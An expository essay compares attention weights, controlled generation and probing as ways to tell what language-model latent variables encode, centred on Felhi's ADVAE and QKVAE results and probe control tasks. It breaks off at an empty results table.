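# Attention weights, controlled generation and probing as explanations of what language model latent variables encode

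## Latent variables, attention weights and probes

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, usually one word or word fragment at a time, based on the words before it. To do this, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, arranged in vectors (lists of numbers). Engineers specify the training procedure but not what these vectors mean, so anyone who wants to know whether a vector encodes, for example, the grammatical subject of a sentence has to study the trained model.

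Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, sort methods for investigating language models into probing, attribution and causal intervention. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's internal vectors, without changing the model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether a classifier could recover syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer of a network. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It computes explicit attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much each position in a text takes from the others. Researchers could plot these weights without training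 a probe, but they soon disagreed about whether the plots explained the model. Intervention means changing an internal quantity, letting the rest of the computation run as usual, and observing the effect on the output. When the output is generated text, researchers usually call this controlled generation.

### Four things called a latent variable

"Latent" just means unobserved, and people apply the term to quantities that have little else in common.

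In statistics, a latent variable is a hidden factor that produced the data. Someone who writes "a woman is talking on a train" has a person, an activity and a place in mind. These factors shape the sentence, but the dataset contains only the words. If such factors exist, they are outside any neural network.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has its own latent variables, which are vectors it samples from a probability distribution that it computes for each sentence. The model's designers intend these vectors to represent the hidden factors and hope that the two will match.

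Ordinary hidden states are the vectors a network computes at each layer and position. They usually involve no random sampling, and nobody designed any one of them to represent anything. They are latent only in the loose sense that they do not appear in the text.

Many language models write out intermediate steps in words before they answer. Latent reasoning models, a newer case, replace some or all of these steps with continuous vectors, which go back into the network as input without first being converted to words. These vectors are mechanically similar to hidden states, but they take the place of text that a person could read.

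The most important distinction is between the factors that generated the data and the variables that a model learned, because good training does not necessarily make them the same. *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (Felhi, 2023) gives a small example. If two independent numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are drawn from the same bell curve, their sum and difference are also independent of each other, so independence alone cannot identify the original pair. If "who" and "doing what" behaved like $x_1$ and $x_2$, a model could store a blend of both in each of two variables and fit the data equally well, and neither variable would represent the subject alone.

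Researchers call the separation of factors into different variables disentanglement. Felhi cites a general proof by Locatello and colleagues that, without some further bias in the model or the data, learned variables are not guaranteed to line up with any particular set of factors. He also cites Rolinek and colleagues, who found that VAEs as usually built behave somewhat like principal component analysis, which picks out directions of variation in order of size. This reduces the problem when factors differ in how much variation they cause, but does not remove it, so "the subject variable" is a hypothesis about a model until someone tests it.

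### How a VAE works

Kingma and Welling introduced the VAE in 2014. It has two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a sentence and outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve for each latent variable, and the program draws a value from each curve. The decoder takes these values and is trained to reproduce the original sentence. In text models the decoder is normally a language model, which generates each word from the latent values and the words already generated. The VAE also has a prior, a fixed distribution (almost always a standard bell curve centred on zero) that describes which values the variables take before any sentence comes in. After training, the program can generate new text without the encoder, by drawing values from the prior and passing them to the decoder.

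Ideally training would maximise the probability $p(x)$ that the model gives to each sentence $x$ in the data. Computing it would mean adding up the contributions of every possible value of the latent variables $z$, which is rarely feasible. So training pushes up a quantity that can never exceed the logarithm of that probability:

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big]$$

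Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution, $p(x|z)$ is the decoder and $p(z)$ is the prior. The first term on the right, the reconstruction term, measures how probable the decoder makes the original sentence, averaged over draws from the encoder. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and equals zero when they are identical. It penalizes encodings that stray from the prior.

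The two terms conflict. The penalty pushes all the encodings into one region, and the decoder has to produce decent sentences from that region, so a researcher can alter an encoding and usually still get a well-formed sentence. Bowman and colleagues, who first built language models this way, called this a smooth latent space. In a plain autoencoder, which lacks the penalty, altered encodings often decode to nonsense. Any test that changes a latent variable and reads the result depends on this smoothness.

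The penalty can also cause posterior collapse, in which the latent variables hold no information about the input even though they remain part of the architecture. A strong decoder can predict each word quite well from the preceding words alone, so the encoder can bring the penalty to zero by outputting the prior for every sentence. One common remedy is to multiply the penalty by a number below 1. Felhi used 0.3 and 0.4, having seen no collapse in his models with values below 0.5.

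### The attention formula

A transformer keeps a vector for each position in a text and updates it layer by layer. Attention is the step at which positions exchange information. From the vectors the network computes, by multiplication with learned matrices, a query for the position that receives information, and a key and a value for every position that might supply it. For a receiving position $j$ and supplying positions $i$,

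$$\alpha_{ji}=\frac{\exp(q_j\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_j\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad \text{output}_j=\sum_i \alpha_{ji}\,v_i$$

The dot product $q_j\cdot k_i$ measures how well the query and key match. Dividing it by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the vectors, keeps the computation numerically stable. The softmax then exponentiates each scaled score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive attention weights that sum to 1. The output is the sum of the values, weighted by these attention weights.

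Attention is called self-attention when the queries and keys come from the same sequence, and cross-attention when they come from different sets of vectors. A latent variable can attend to a sentence through cross-attention, with the variable supplying the query and the words supplying the keys and values. As an invented example, suppose a variable's query scores 3 against the key for "woman" in "a woman is talking on a train", and 0 against the keys for the other six words. Since $e^3\approx 20.1$ and $e^0=1$, the weight on "woman" is 20.1/26.1, about 0.77, and each other word gets about 0.04.

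The 0.77 is easy to overinterpret because it is only a share of a value vector, and a large share of a vector close to zero contributes almost nothing. The value vector at "woman" may also contain information from neighbouring words, mixed in by earlier layers. Real transformers run several attention operations (heads) side by side in every layer, add the result to the vector that was already there, and pass the sum through a further network without attention. Getting a single weight between a variable and a word therefore requires combining many, which Felhi does by averaging over heads and layers.

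### One sentence, three tests

Felhi's model is a VAE whose latent variables exchange information with words through cross-attention. It learned from short English sentences of very regular structure. One of Felhi's examples is "A woman is talking on a train." Suppose one of the model's latent variables, $z_1$, appears to encode the subject. How could a researcher check whether it does?

The quickest check is to find which of the seven words has the largest attention weight with $z_1$ when the encoder processes the sentence. One sentence is weak evidence, so Felhi counts how often, over many sentences, a variable's largest weight falls on a word in the subject. A high count is evidence about where the information in $z_1$ came from, but not about what that information is. For example, $z_1$ might use "woman" only to encode that the subject is singular, which the decoder needs in order to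 write "is" instead of "are".

A probe tests directly what $z_1$ encodes. The researcher would run the encoder on a few thousand sentences, store the value of $z_1$ for each, label each sentence with its subject, train a simple classifier on most of the pairs, and test it on the rest. If "a man" were the subject of 30% of the sentences, a classifier that always guessed "a man" would score 30%, so the probe has to score higher than that. If it scored 85% (the figures are again invented), the subject would be decodable from $z_1$, meaning that the variable contains information a classifier can use to predict the subject.

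But the classifier may have detected something else that correlates with the subject. If sentences about guitars in the data are mostly about men, a probe could still guess "a man" fairly often from a variable that encoded only the object. Millière and Buckner mention this risk of spurious correlation, which researchers try to limit with control tasks such as retraining the same classifier on random labels. They also raise a deeper worry, that a probe may recover information the system doesn't use. If someone threw block letters into a pond, a good enough apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, but it would be odd to conclude that the pond represents the word.

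To test whether the model uses $z_1$ in producing subjects, the researcher draws a new value for it from the prior, keeps every other latent variable fixed, and has the decoder generate a new sentence. If the subject changes in a large share of repetitions, the model uses $z_1$ for this purpose. Felhi also swapped the values of $z_1$ between two sentences. With the value from "people are sitting on the beach", a sentence about a woman became "people are talking on a train", and the other became "a woman is sitting on the beach". Such results are rarely cleaner. The test follows the interventionist account of causation, which Millière and Buckner take from the philosophy of science. On this account, one thing directly causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second, or its probabilities, with everything else in the system held fixed.

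Some of Felhi's examples are harder to interpret. He took "a man and woman are sitting on a couch", resampled the variable associated with the verb, and got "a man and woman are running on a grassy field". The verb changed as intended, but so did the couch, presumably because people don't usually run on couches. Felhi calls this co-adaptation, meaning that the decoder adjusts other parts of the sentence to fit the part that the researcher altered. Someone who only counted changed objects would conclude that the verb variable controls the object. So a changed output shows that the decoder uses a variable, but it may not show exactly what the variable contributes.

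The tests therefore measure different things: where the information came from, whether a classifier can read it out, and whether the model uses it. Their results can differ for the same variable even when every test works correctly. Suppose that $z_1$ and another variable, $z_3$, both encode the subject, but the decoder takes it only from $z_3$. The attention weights would point to "woman" and the probe would do well, but resampling $z_1$ would not change the subject. Alternatively, $z_1$ might control the subject through a code too complex for a simple classifier to decode. The probe would then fail, but resampling $z_1$ would have a strong effect.

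All of this also applies, with some changes, to models without a VAE. An ordinary hidden state has no prior to draw from, so a researcher who wants to replace it typically uses a state from the same model's run on another sentence. The researcher can instead set the state to zero, or steer the model by adding a chosen direction to the state. With any of these methods, the altered state may be one that the model would never have produced on its own.

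### Faithfulness and plausibility

Attention maps convince people easily, which is a reason for caution. A bright square where "woman" meets the subject variable is convincing because it is what someone who knows grammar would expect to see. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have one without the other. For example, if engineers train a second network on human-written explanations to explain one network's decisions, its explanations will probably sound sensible, but nothing ensures that they reflect how that network made its decisions.

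They illustrate the harm with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge would trust it without good reason.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation can help people without being faithful, so its usefulness is not a test of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlighting looks sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out asking people to judge whether an explanation is faithful, because people who could tell would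 not need the explanation. Scoring explanations against human-provided correct answers fails too, they argue, because a model can be wrong, or right for strange reasons. They apply the same standards to models that are supposedly interpretable by design, giving attention as an example of a mechanism with that reputation and noting that work from 2019 had already put its faithfulness in doubt.

This is a reason to use all the tests on $z_1$ carefully. "Subject" is a category from human grammar, and a probe that predicts it well shows that a variable agrees with that category, but doesn't show that the model's own computation uses subjects. Even the swapped sentence, "people are talking on a train", is persuasive partly because it reads so well, though the test does have the merit that it could have come out otherwise. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires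 any check of an explanation to be able to refute it, and cites earlier work on explanation methods that can't be explaining anything about the model, because their output stays the same after its weights are randomised.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so critics can always find an input on which the explanation and the model diverge, and producing counterexamples to one method after another is not very useful. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* adopts the same graded view six years later. Researchers still dispute how to measure the degree of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found three different assumptions behind the tests then in use, and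 left the question of whether those assumptions hold to later work.

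## The case for attention and controlled generation in place of probes

Felhi, Le Roux and Seddah proposed doing without probes in a 2021 workshop paper, *Towards Unsupervised Content Disentanglement in Sentence Representations via Syntactic Roles*. They observed that studies of what language models encode mostly rely on probes and, citing Pimentel and colleagues, that probes have problems of their own. They wrote that their model's attention mechanism and ability to generate text "offer alternatives that do not use probes". Felhi kept the claim in his thesis, where he describes the analysis as working directly on the model's sentences and its internal attention values.

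A probe is a second model with its own training, so when it predicts the subject of a sentence from a vector, a researcher has to work out how much of that success is due to the vector and how much to the probe. Attention weights and generated sentences involve no second model. The encoder multiplies by the attention weights when it computes a latent variable, and the decoder outputs the generated sentences. If information from a sentence can reach the latent variables only through cross-attention, the cross-attention weights are a sensible place to look for where the information in each variable came from.

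Felhi and colleagues built a model with this property. Their results support the claim for controlled generation better than they support it for attention.

### Translating a sentence into variables

The design comes from machine translation, where models with attention had learned to align phrases across languages without labelled matches, even when the languages order the phrases differently. Felhi and colleagues treated a set of latent variables as the target language. Their model, the attention-driven VAE (ADVAE), "translates" each English sentence, whatever its length, into the same small number $L$ of variables, then translates the variables back into English.

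An ordinary transformer encoder first turns the words $w$ into one vector per word. The model also has $L$ learned query vectors, $e_1$ to $e_L$, which are the same for every sentence. These attend to the word vectors through cross-attention, and each query vector comes out as a summary $\tilde z_l$ of whatever it took from the sentence. Two learned linear maps, $M^\mu$ and $M^\sigma$, then convert the summary into the mean and spread of a bell curve, from which the program draws the latent variable:

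$$\tilde z=\mathrm{Dec}\big(e;\,\mathrm{Enc}(w)\big),\qquad z_l\sim\mathcal N\big(M^\mu(\tilde z_l),\ \mathrm{SoftPlus}(M^\sigma(\tilde z_l))\big)$$

$\mathrm{Enc}$ is the transformer encoder, $\mathrm{Dec}$ is the module that performs the cross-attention, and SoftPlus keeps the spread positive. The query vectors do not depend on the sentence, so any difference between two sentences' curves for $z_1$ must come from cross-attention to their words. Training could turn $e_1$ into a query that matches the keys of subjects, but the procedure does not specify this outcome.

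The decoder turns the latent variables back into a sentence. It attaches a learned identifier to each variable, passes the set through another transformer encoder, and writes the sentence one word at a time, attending to the variables at each step. It can draw mostly on $z_1$ when producing "woman" and mostly on $z_2$ when producing "talking".

Felhi trained the models using the VAE objective with a reduced weight $\beta$ on the KL penalty, and no grammatical labels. Felhi expected grammatical roles to emerge anyway because subjects, verbs and objects may account for much of the variation between sentences, and VAEs tend to separate the main directions of variation. The models were small, with two layers and four attention heads per layer. Felhi divided their 768 latent numbers into four variables of 192 or eight of 96.

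### The encoder score and the decoder score

To find out whether the variables correspond to grammatical roles, Felhi and colleagues ran the sentences through spaCy, an off-the-shelf dependency parser, which labels the grammatical relations between words. They used its output to mark the main verb, subject, direct object and prepositional object. In "A woman is talking on a train", "a woman" is the subject and "a train" is the prepositional object.

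The encoder score is a count of attention peaks. For each sentence that contains role $r$, the program finds the word to which variable $l$ gives its largest attention weight, and checks whether that word belongs to the role:

$$\Gamma^{\text{enc}}_{rl}=\frac{1}{T_r}\sum_{j=1}^{T_r}\mathbf 1\big\{\text{the largest } a^{(j)}_{li} \text{ falls on a word } i \text{ of role } r\big\}$$

Here $a^{(j)}_{li}$ is the attention weight of variable $l$ on word $i$ in sentence $j$, averaged over heads and layers, $T_r$ is the number of sentences that contain the role, and $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.9 for the subject means the variable's attention peaks inside the subject in 90% of sentences that have one.

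For the decoder score, the program draws a complete set of latent values from the prior, generates a sentence $w$, redraws variable $l$ alone, and generates a second sentence $\tilde w$. If $\rho_r(w)$ stands for the words that fill role $r$ in sentence $w$, the score is the share of pairs in which those words differ:

$$\Gamma^{\text{dec}}_{rl}=\frac{1}{T_{rl}}\sum_{j=1}^{T_{rl}}\mathbf 1\big\{\rho_r(w^{(j)})\neq\rho_r(\tilde w^{(jl)})\big\}$$

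Felhi used 2,000 starting draws. The decoder always picked the most probable next word, so any difference within a pair comes from the redrawn variable, not from random word choice.

$T_{rl}$ counts only pairs in which both sentences contain the role. The workshop paper also counted pairs in which neither sentence contained it, treating them as unchanged. Felhi corrected this in the thesis, so the figures below come from the thesis. Because of the restriction, the decoder score measures only changes in wording and omits a variable's influence on whether a role appears at all. In many runs, the variable for the verb had the most influence on whether an object appeared, as one would expect, since some verbs take an object and others do not.

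Each procedure gives one number for every combination of role and variable. To summarise them, Felhi adapted a measure called the mutual information gap, which compares the variable that carries the most information about a factor with the runner-up. The original measure requires a known distribution over the factor, and nobody has an agreed distribution over phrases such as "a woman", so he put the influence scores in its place. With invented decoder scores for three variables, the calculation goes like this:

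| | Subject | Verb | Direct object | Prepositional object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| $z_2$ | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| $z_3$ | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Gap between the top two | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The four gaps add up to 1.20 out of a possible 4. A model would reach 4 only if, for every role, one variable always had an effect and no other variable ever did. The gap for direct objects is small even though $z_3$ changes them 60% of the time, because $z_2$ changes them nearly as often.

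The total cannot show whether different roles have different variables. If $z_1$ changed every role 90% of the time and the other variables changed each role 10% of the time, the total would be 3.2, but nobody could use the model to change only the subject. So Felhi also counts how many distinct variables rank first for at least one role. In the table the count is 3, since $z_3$ ranks first for both kinds of object. This problem occurred when he trained an ADVAE on 1.5 million sentences from Wikipedia with $\beta=0.3$. The decoder score was 1.72, about twice the score on his main dataset, but the count of distinct variables was 1.

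### Results on regular sentences

The main experiments used 90,000 training sentences from SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, plus 5,000 each for development and testing. Felhi chose SNLI because its sentences average about nine words and are similar in structure but differ in vocabulary.

Only the ADVAE has attention weights between latent variables and words, so he compared its encoder with a position baseline, which predicts that each role sits at its median position in the dataset, regardless of the sentence. This baseline is hard to beat because English word order is rigid and the sentences are short. For the decoder, he compared the ADVAE with two other VAEs. The sequence VAE uses LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. The Transformer VAE averages the word vectors into a single latent vector and has no cross-attention. The results are averages over five runs,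 except the sequence VAE's, which must come from more because five whole numbers cannot average 1.70.

| Model | $\beta$ | Encoder score | Distinct variables, encoder | Decoder score | Distinct variables, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position baseline | – | 0.98 | 3.0 | – | – |
| Sequence VAE | 0.3 | – | – | 0.43 | 1.7 |
| Sequence VAE | 0.4 | – | – | 0.91 | 1.4 |
| Transformer VAE | 0.3 | – | – | 0.08 | 3.0 |
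| Transformer VAE | 0.4 | – | – | 0.11 | 3.8 |
| ADVAE, 4 variables | 0.3 | 1.48 | 3.0 | 0.78 | 3.0 |
| ADVAE, 4 variables | 0.4 | 1.43 | 3.0 | 0.84 | 3.0 |
| ADVAE, 8 variables | 0.3 | 1.34 | 3.8 | 0.62 | 3.2 |
| ADVAE, 8 variables | 0.4 | 1.75 | 2.8 | 0.80 | 3.0 |

The four-variable ADVAE scores 1.48 on the encoder side against 0.98 for the baseline, so its attention follows grammatical roles better than a fixed position would. But the baseline gets two-thirds of that score without using any information from the sentence. The result also varies widely across runs at $\beta=0.4$, with a standard deviation of 0.79, so some runs probably scored below the baseline.

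The attention result looks weaker for subjects when it is broken down by role. The thesis's appendix gives this breakdown using slightly older encoder figures, which total 1.30 instead of 1.48. For subjects, the gap is 0.65 for the ADVAE and 0.70 for the baseline. The ADVAE's advantage comes from verbs (0.28 against 0.12) and prepositional objects (0.29 against 0.04). For a variable like $z_1$ in the running example, attention to the subject is therefore hard to distinguish from attention to the start of the sentence.

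On the decoder side, the sequence VAE has the highest score in the table, 0.91, but it controls all four roles with only 1.4 variables on average. In the Transformer VAE, different variables rank first for different roles, but by very small margins. Only the ADVAE has a substantial score and also separates the roles, usually into three variables, with direct and prepositional objects sharing one. Because the Transformer VAE does so badly, Felhi attributes the ADVAE's success to cross-attention rather than to transformers in general.

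Almost all of the ADVAE's decoder score comes from verbs and subjects. With four variables and $\beta=0.4$, the gap is 0.47 for verbs and 0.31 for subjects, but only 0.04 for direct objects and 0.01 for prepositional objects. Felhi's evidence that one variable controls a role more than any other variable does is therefore about subjects and verbs.

The comparison may also be unfair. In the two other VAEs, Felhi redrew one number at a time from a latent vector of 16 or 32. In the ADVAE he redrew a whole variable, which is a quarter of the latent vector when there are four variables. He argues that this favours the other models, because it is harder to encode several roles in one number than in 192. That is true of separation, but redrawing so little of the latent vector may often leave the sentence unchanged, which would lower their scores.

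The models also store very different amounts of information. The KL term, which is zero when the latent variables contain nothing about the sentence, was 1.2 to 2.8 for the sequence VAE, 8 to 13 for the Transformer VAE, and 28 to 43 for the four-variable ADVAE. The sequence VAE was close to posterior collapse, so its latent variables held little information to separate. The ADVAE reconstructed sentences far better than the other two models, but its estimated upper bound on perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was also higher. Felhi notes that this bound is less tight when the KL term is large, so the ADVAE may be a better language model than the bound suggests.

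Felhi repeated the experiments on Yelp restaurant reviews, which are about as long as the SNLI sentences but much less regular (one is just "terrible"). The position baseline fell to 0.33, and the four-variable ADVAE stayed ahead of it with 0.48 and 0.54 at the two values of $\beta$. But its decoder scores were only 0.23 and 0.22, less than half the sequence VAE's 0.49, and it separated about 2.2 roles, compared with about 2 for the sequence VAE. With eight variables it separated about three, at similarly low scores. Felhi concludes that the pattern from SNLI holds with smaller margins. That seems generous for controlled generation, because the demonstration depends on sentences as regular as SNLI's.

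### Co-adaptation

The decoder scores are lower than the encoder scores on SNLI. Felhi attributes this to co-adaptation, which arises because the prior draws each latent variable independently and can therefore combine a verb with an object that makes no sense with it.

In the swap experiments, exchanging the verb variables of "people are sitting on the beach" and "a woman is talking on a train" changed the first sentence to "people are talking on a beach", as intended. The second became "a woman is standing on a train", with a verb that came from neither sentence. Exchanging the object variables of the train sentence and "a man is playing with his dog" produced "a man is playing the guitar with a goal" and "a woman is performing a trick", neither of which contains the other sentence's object.

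Felhi distinguishes entanglement from co-adaptation. A representation is entangled if, for example, the variable for the verb also stores part of the object. In co-adaptation, the variables are cleanly separated but the decoder mixes their effects, so only the output looks entangled. The distinction makes sense, but the decoder score cannot separate the two cases, because redrawing the variable for the verb changes the object in both. Felhi takes it as a sign of mixing in the decoder that the encoder scores are more sharply concentrated than the decoder scores. This inference holds only if attention weights show what each variable contains, which is still in question.

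Some of Felhi's own examples fit entanglement better. When he redrew the object variable for "the memorial woman is happy", the decoder wrote "the memorial is happy". The subject changed, although neither sentence has an object to which it could have adapted. One example cannot show how common this is, but one could count how often another role changed among pairs in which the redrawn variable left its own role unchanged. Felhi's scores do not measure this because they count each role separately.

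They also treat every difference in wording alike. Resampling the object variable changed "a man is wearing a green jacket and a ship" to "the man is wearing a hat". The subject counts as changed because "a man" became "the man", just as it would if "a man" had become "two dogs". Some of the apparent influence of object variables on subjects may only be a change of article.

Felhi tried to remove co-adaptation by changing the prior. In a hierarchical version of the ADVAE, the program draws one set of variables, and a learned network then draws the next set based on the first. If the verb variable came out as "running", a well-trained network could draw an object that suits it, leaving the decoder nothing to repair. The experiment did not work. With two or three levels and four variables per level, decoder scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.69. Encoder scores fell much further, to between 0.32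 and 0.90, with every average below the position baseline. Some runs came close to the standard ADVAE and others failed completely. Felhi plausibly blames the known difficulty of training hierarchical latent variables, so the result doesn't rule out the idea. The experiment also showed that attention could lose most of its alignment with grammatical roles while control over the output declined only moderately.

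### Separate variables for keys and values

While inspecting the Yelp models, Felhi noticed that some variables controlled structure, such as whether a review contained a list. He suspected that this made content harder to control, because when resampling a variable rearranges the sentence, it is hard to change one role without changing the rest. *Exploiting Inductive Bias in Transformers for Unsupervised Disentanglement of Syntax and Semantics* (Felhi, Le Roux and Seddah, 2022) had already introduced a model with a separate variable for structure.

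QKVAE is named after the queries, keys and values of attention. Keys are used to select values, which carry the content. In the ADVAE, each latent variable supplies its own key and value, whereas in QKVAE's decoder, one extra latent variable supplies all the keys and the others supply the values.

Felhi and colleagues illustrate the intended effect with four values that stand for "child", "to wear", "cloak" and "winter". One set of keys labels the first three as subject, verb and direct object and leaves the fourth unused, producing "A child wears a cloak." Another set makes "cloak" the subject of a passive verb, "child" the agent and "winter" a prepositional object, producing "A cloak is worn, in winter, by a child". This example is idealised. The keys in a trained model are continuous vectors spread over several heads and layers, and they need not correspond to grammatical roles.

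The test of this separation used sentences that each had two companions, a paraphrase and a sentence with similar grammar but a different meaning. The sentence was closer to its paraphrase in 89% of cases when compared using the content variables, but in only 26% when compared using the key variable, so the two did specialise. In an ADVAE trained on the same data, even the variable most sensitive to meaning placed the sentence closer to its paraphrase in only about 40% of cases, so the model's variables reflected grammatical form more than content. When a model has no separate variable for structure, a variable labelled "the subject" may also encode sentence structure.

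When QKVAE combined the content of one sentence with the grammar of another, its output matched the grammar well but the meaning only loosely. Given the content of "we have destroyed the 49th armored division" and the grammar of "concomitant usage is not recommended", it produced "this military force will be destroyed". A comparable model trained on labelled paraphrases needed more than 50,000 examples to outperform QKVAE on both grammar and meaning.

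Felhi's thesis uses the two role scores again to compare QKVAE with ADVAE. On SNLI, with four content variables and $\beta=0.4$, QKVAE had a higher decoder score (1.31 against 0.84) but a lower encoder score (1.06 against 1.43). The same was true on Yelp, where its decoder score was 0.87 against 0.22 and its encoder score was 0.46 against 0.54. Felhi's explanation for the lower encoder scores is that a content variable's role in QKVAE depends on the keys, so the variable attends to different roles in sentences with different structures. That is reasonable, but someone who chose between the two models by their attention would still prefer ADVAE, which gives less control over the text.

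### How much of the probe is gone

These methods "do not use probes" in the narrow sense that nobody trains a classifier on the latent variables, but they still need labels. To say that a variable encodes the subject, a researcher needs to know which words are the subject, and Felhi gets this from spaCy, itself a trained model. The advantage over a probe is that the parser takes only text as input, so its training cannot make the latent variables appear to have structure they lack.

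Felhi's extraction of syntactic roles can be wrong, however. In the Yelp sentence "i was originally told it would take _num_ mins", it labels "told" as the verb and "it" as its subject, though the person told was the writer. In the SNLI sentence "people are outside playing baseball", it finds a subject and an object but no verb. Felhi repeated the role analysis with a second parser, UDPipe, and reached the same conclusions on SNLI. So the labels are probably good enough for regular sentences, but he acknowledges that they add a lot of noise on Yelp.

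The methods also apply to fewer models than probes do. Anyone can train a probe on an existing model, but scoring attention between words and latent variables requires a model that forms its latent variables through attention. Felhi could not compute the encoder score for either of the other VAEs. Controlled generation applies to more models than attention scoring, since it needs only a decoder and a way to change its input.

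The encoder score can be misleading because it averages attention weights across layers and heads. With two layers of four heads, each variable has eight weights for each word. Suppose one head gives 0.9 to "woman" and nothing to "train", while the other seven give 0.05 to "woman" and 0.3 to "train". The averages are about 0.16 and 0.26, so the score is highest for "train", even if only the value vectors in the first head affect the latent variable. Felhi also checked the two layers separately. The trend held in both, and the first layer showed the clearest match between variables and roles. He chose not to single out heads because he wanted to describe the attention network as a whole.

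In the encoder equation, the latent variables also attend to $\mathrm{Enc}(w)$ rather than to the words $w$ themselves, so self-attention has already mixed information between words before any latent variable receives it. The variables may also receive information from each other. Felhi's thesis describes the query vectors as using cross-attention without self-attention, but the equations in the QKVAE paper give them a standard transformer decoder, which includes self-attention. In that case, information about the subject could reach $z_1$ through $z_3$, and the attention weights between $z_1$ and the words would not reflect it.

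This matters little if attention and controlled generation agree about which variable goes with which role. They agree in the four-variable ADVAE that Felhi displays, where both methods give their highest scores to the same three variables, one each for subjects, verbs and objects. They disagree in a model with 16 variables, for which the thesis prints both sets of scores. The two sets appear to come from the same trained model, although Felhi doesn't say so outright.

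| Variable | Attention peaks on the subject | Redrawing it changes the subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 29% |
| 7 | 88% | 26% |
| 8 | 30% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 52% |

Felhi groups variables 0, 7 and 8 as subject variables, and attention ranks them in the right order. But variable 10 has the most control over the subject, and anyone who used attention alone would have dismissed it because it almost never attends most strongly to the subject.

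Attention identifies variable 0 as a subject variable more clearly than any other in the model, but redrawing it changes the verb in 54% of pairs, almost twice as often as it changes the subject. The verb adapting to a new subject cannot explain all of these changes, because even if every new subject came with a new verb, the verb would still have changed without the subject in roughly a quarter of pairs.

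Several explanations are possible. Variable 10 may get its information about the subject from another word, perhaps the auxiliary "is" or the full stop, after self-attention has carried it there. The encoder score uses only the largest attention weights, so it may miss smaller ones that variable 10 depends on. Or variable 0 may store the subject faithfully while the decoder ignores much of it. A probe would be useful for detecting this last case. Blocking variable 0's attention to the subject and then regenerating the sentence would help decide between these explanations. In the thesis's work on the ADVAE and QKVAE, Felhi never tested the encoder score by altering the attention weights.

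## The case for probing

Attention weights and generated sentences did not show whether Felhi's variable 0 stores the subject, since the decoder may ignore much of what the variable contains. Training a probe on the variable could settle the question.

Researchers who favour probing treat it as ordinary hypothesis testing. They choose a property in advance, test whether a probe can predict it on new examples, and use the score to compare layers or models. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, criticise probes on other grounds but accept that they can be indispensable, for example for testing whether a speech model stores the speaker's identity. Storing it is a privacy problem even if the model never uses it, because someone else could extract it.

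### Linear and structural probes

A linear probe computes the probability of each label $y$ from a vector $h$ as

$$p(y\mid h)=\mathrm{softmax}(Ah+b)$$

The matrix $A$ has one row per label, and each row scores its label by a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$. Training adjusts only $A$ and $b$. With two labels, such as singular and plural, training searches for a flat boundary with the singular vectors on one side and the plural vectors on the other.

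*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) reviews the arguments for and against keeping the probe this simple. A linear probe finds only information that is easily accessible in the vector. But a model might encode a useful property in a way no flat boundary can capture, and only a more complex probe, such as a small neural network with hidden layers, would detect it.

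A probe can also test for a structure instead of a label. In 2019, Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe, which tests whether the vectors of a sentence reflect its syntax tree. The probe learns one matrix $B$ and measures the distance between two words as

$$d(i,j)=\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

Training adjusts $B$ so that this distance comes as close as possible to the number of links between the words in the tree. If the tree for "A woman is talking on a train" links "talking" directly to both "woman" and "train", those two words are two links apart, although they are five positions apart in the sentence. A probe that had learned only word order would place them much too far apart.

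Hewitt and Manning found that distances between the vectors correlated highly with the tree. According to Shen and colleagues, later experiments on specially designed sentences confirmed that BERT, a transformer from 2018, encodes some syntax, and also showed how hard it is to separate syntax from meaning and from the closeness of words in a sentence.

### Control tasks

A probe's high score may reflect what the probe learned in training as well as what the vector encodes. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a vector preserves everything about its input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

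A control task, which has the same possible answers as the real task but random labels, is a way to estimate how much the probe contributes. In the experiment, the real task was to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary received a random tag and kept it in every sentence, so "train" might always be an adverb. The random tags have no connection to English, so the probe has to memorise the tag for each word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

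Hewitt and Liang tested vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs, using about 40,000 training sentences. The accuracies are percentages, and the selectivity of 4.2 presumably comes from unrounded figures.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
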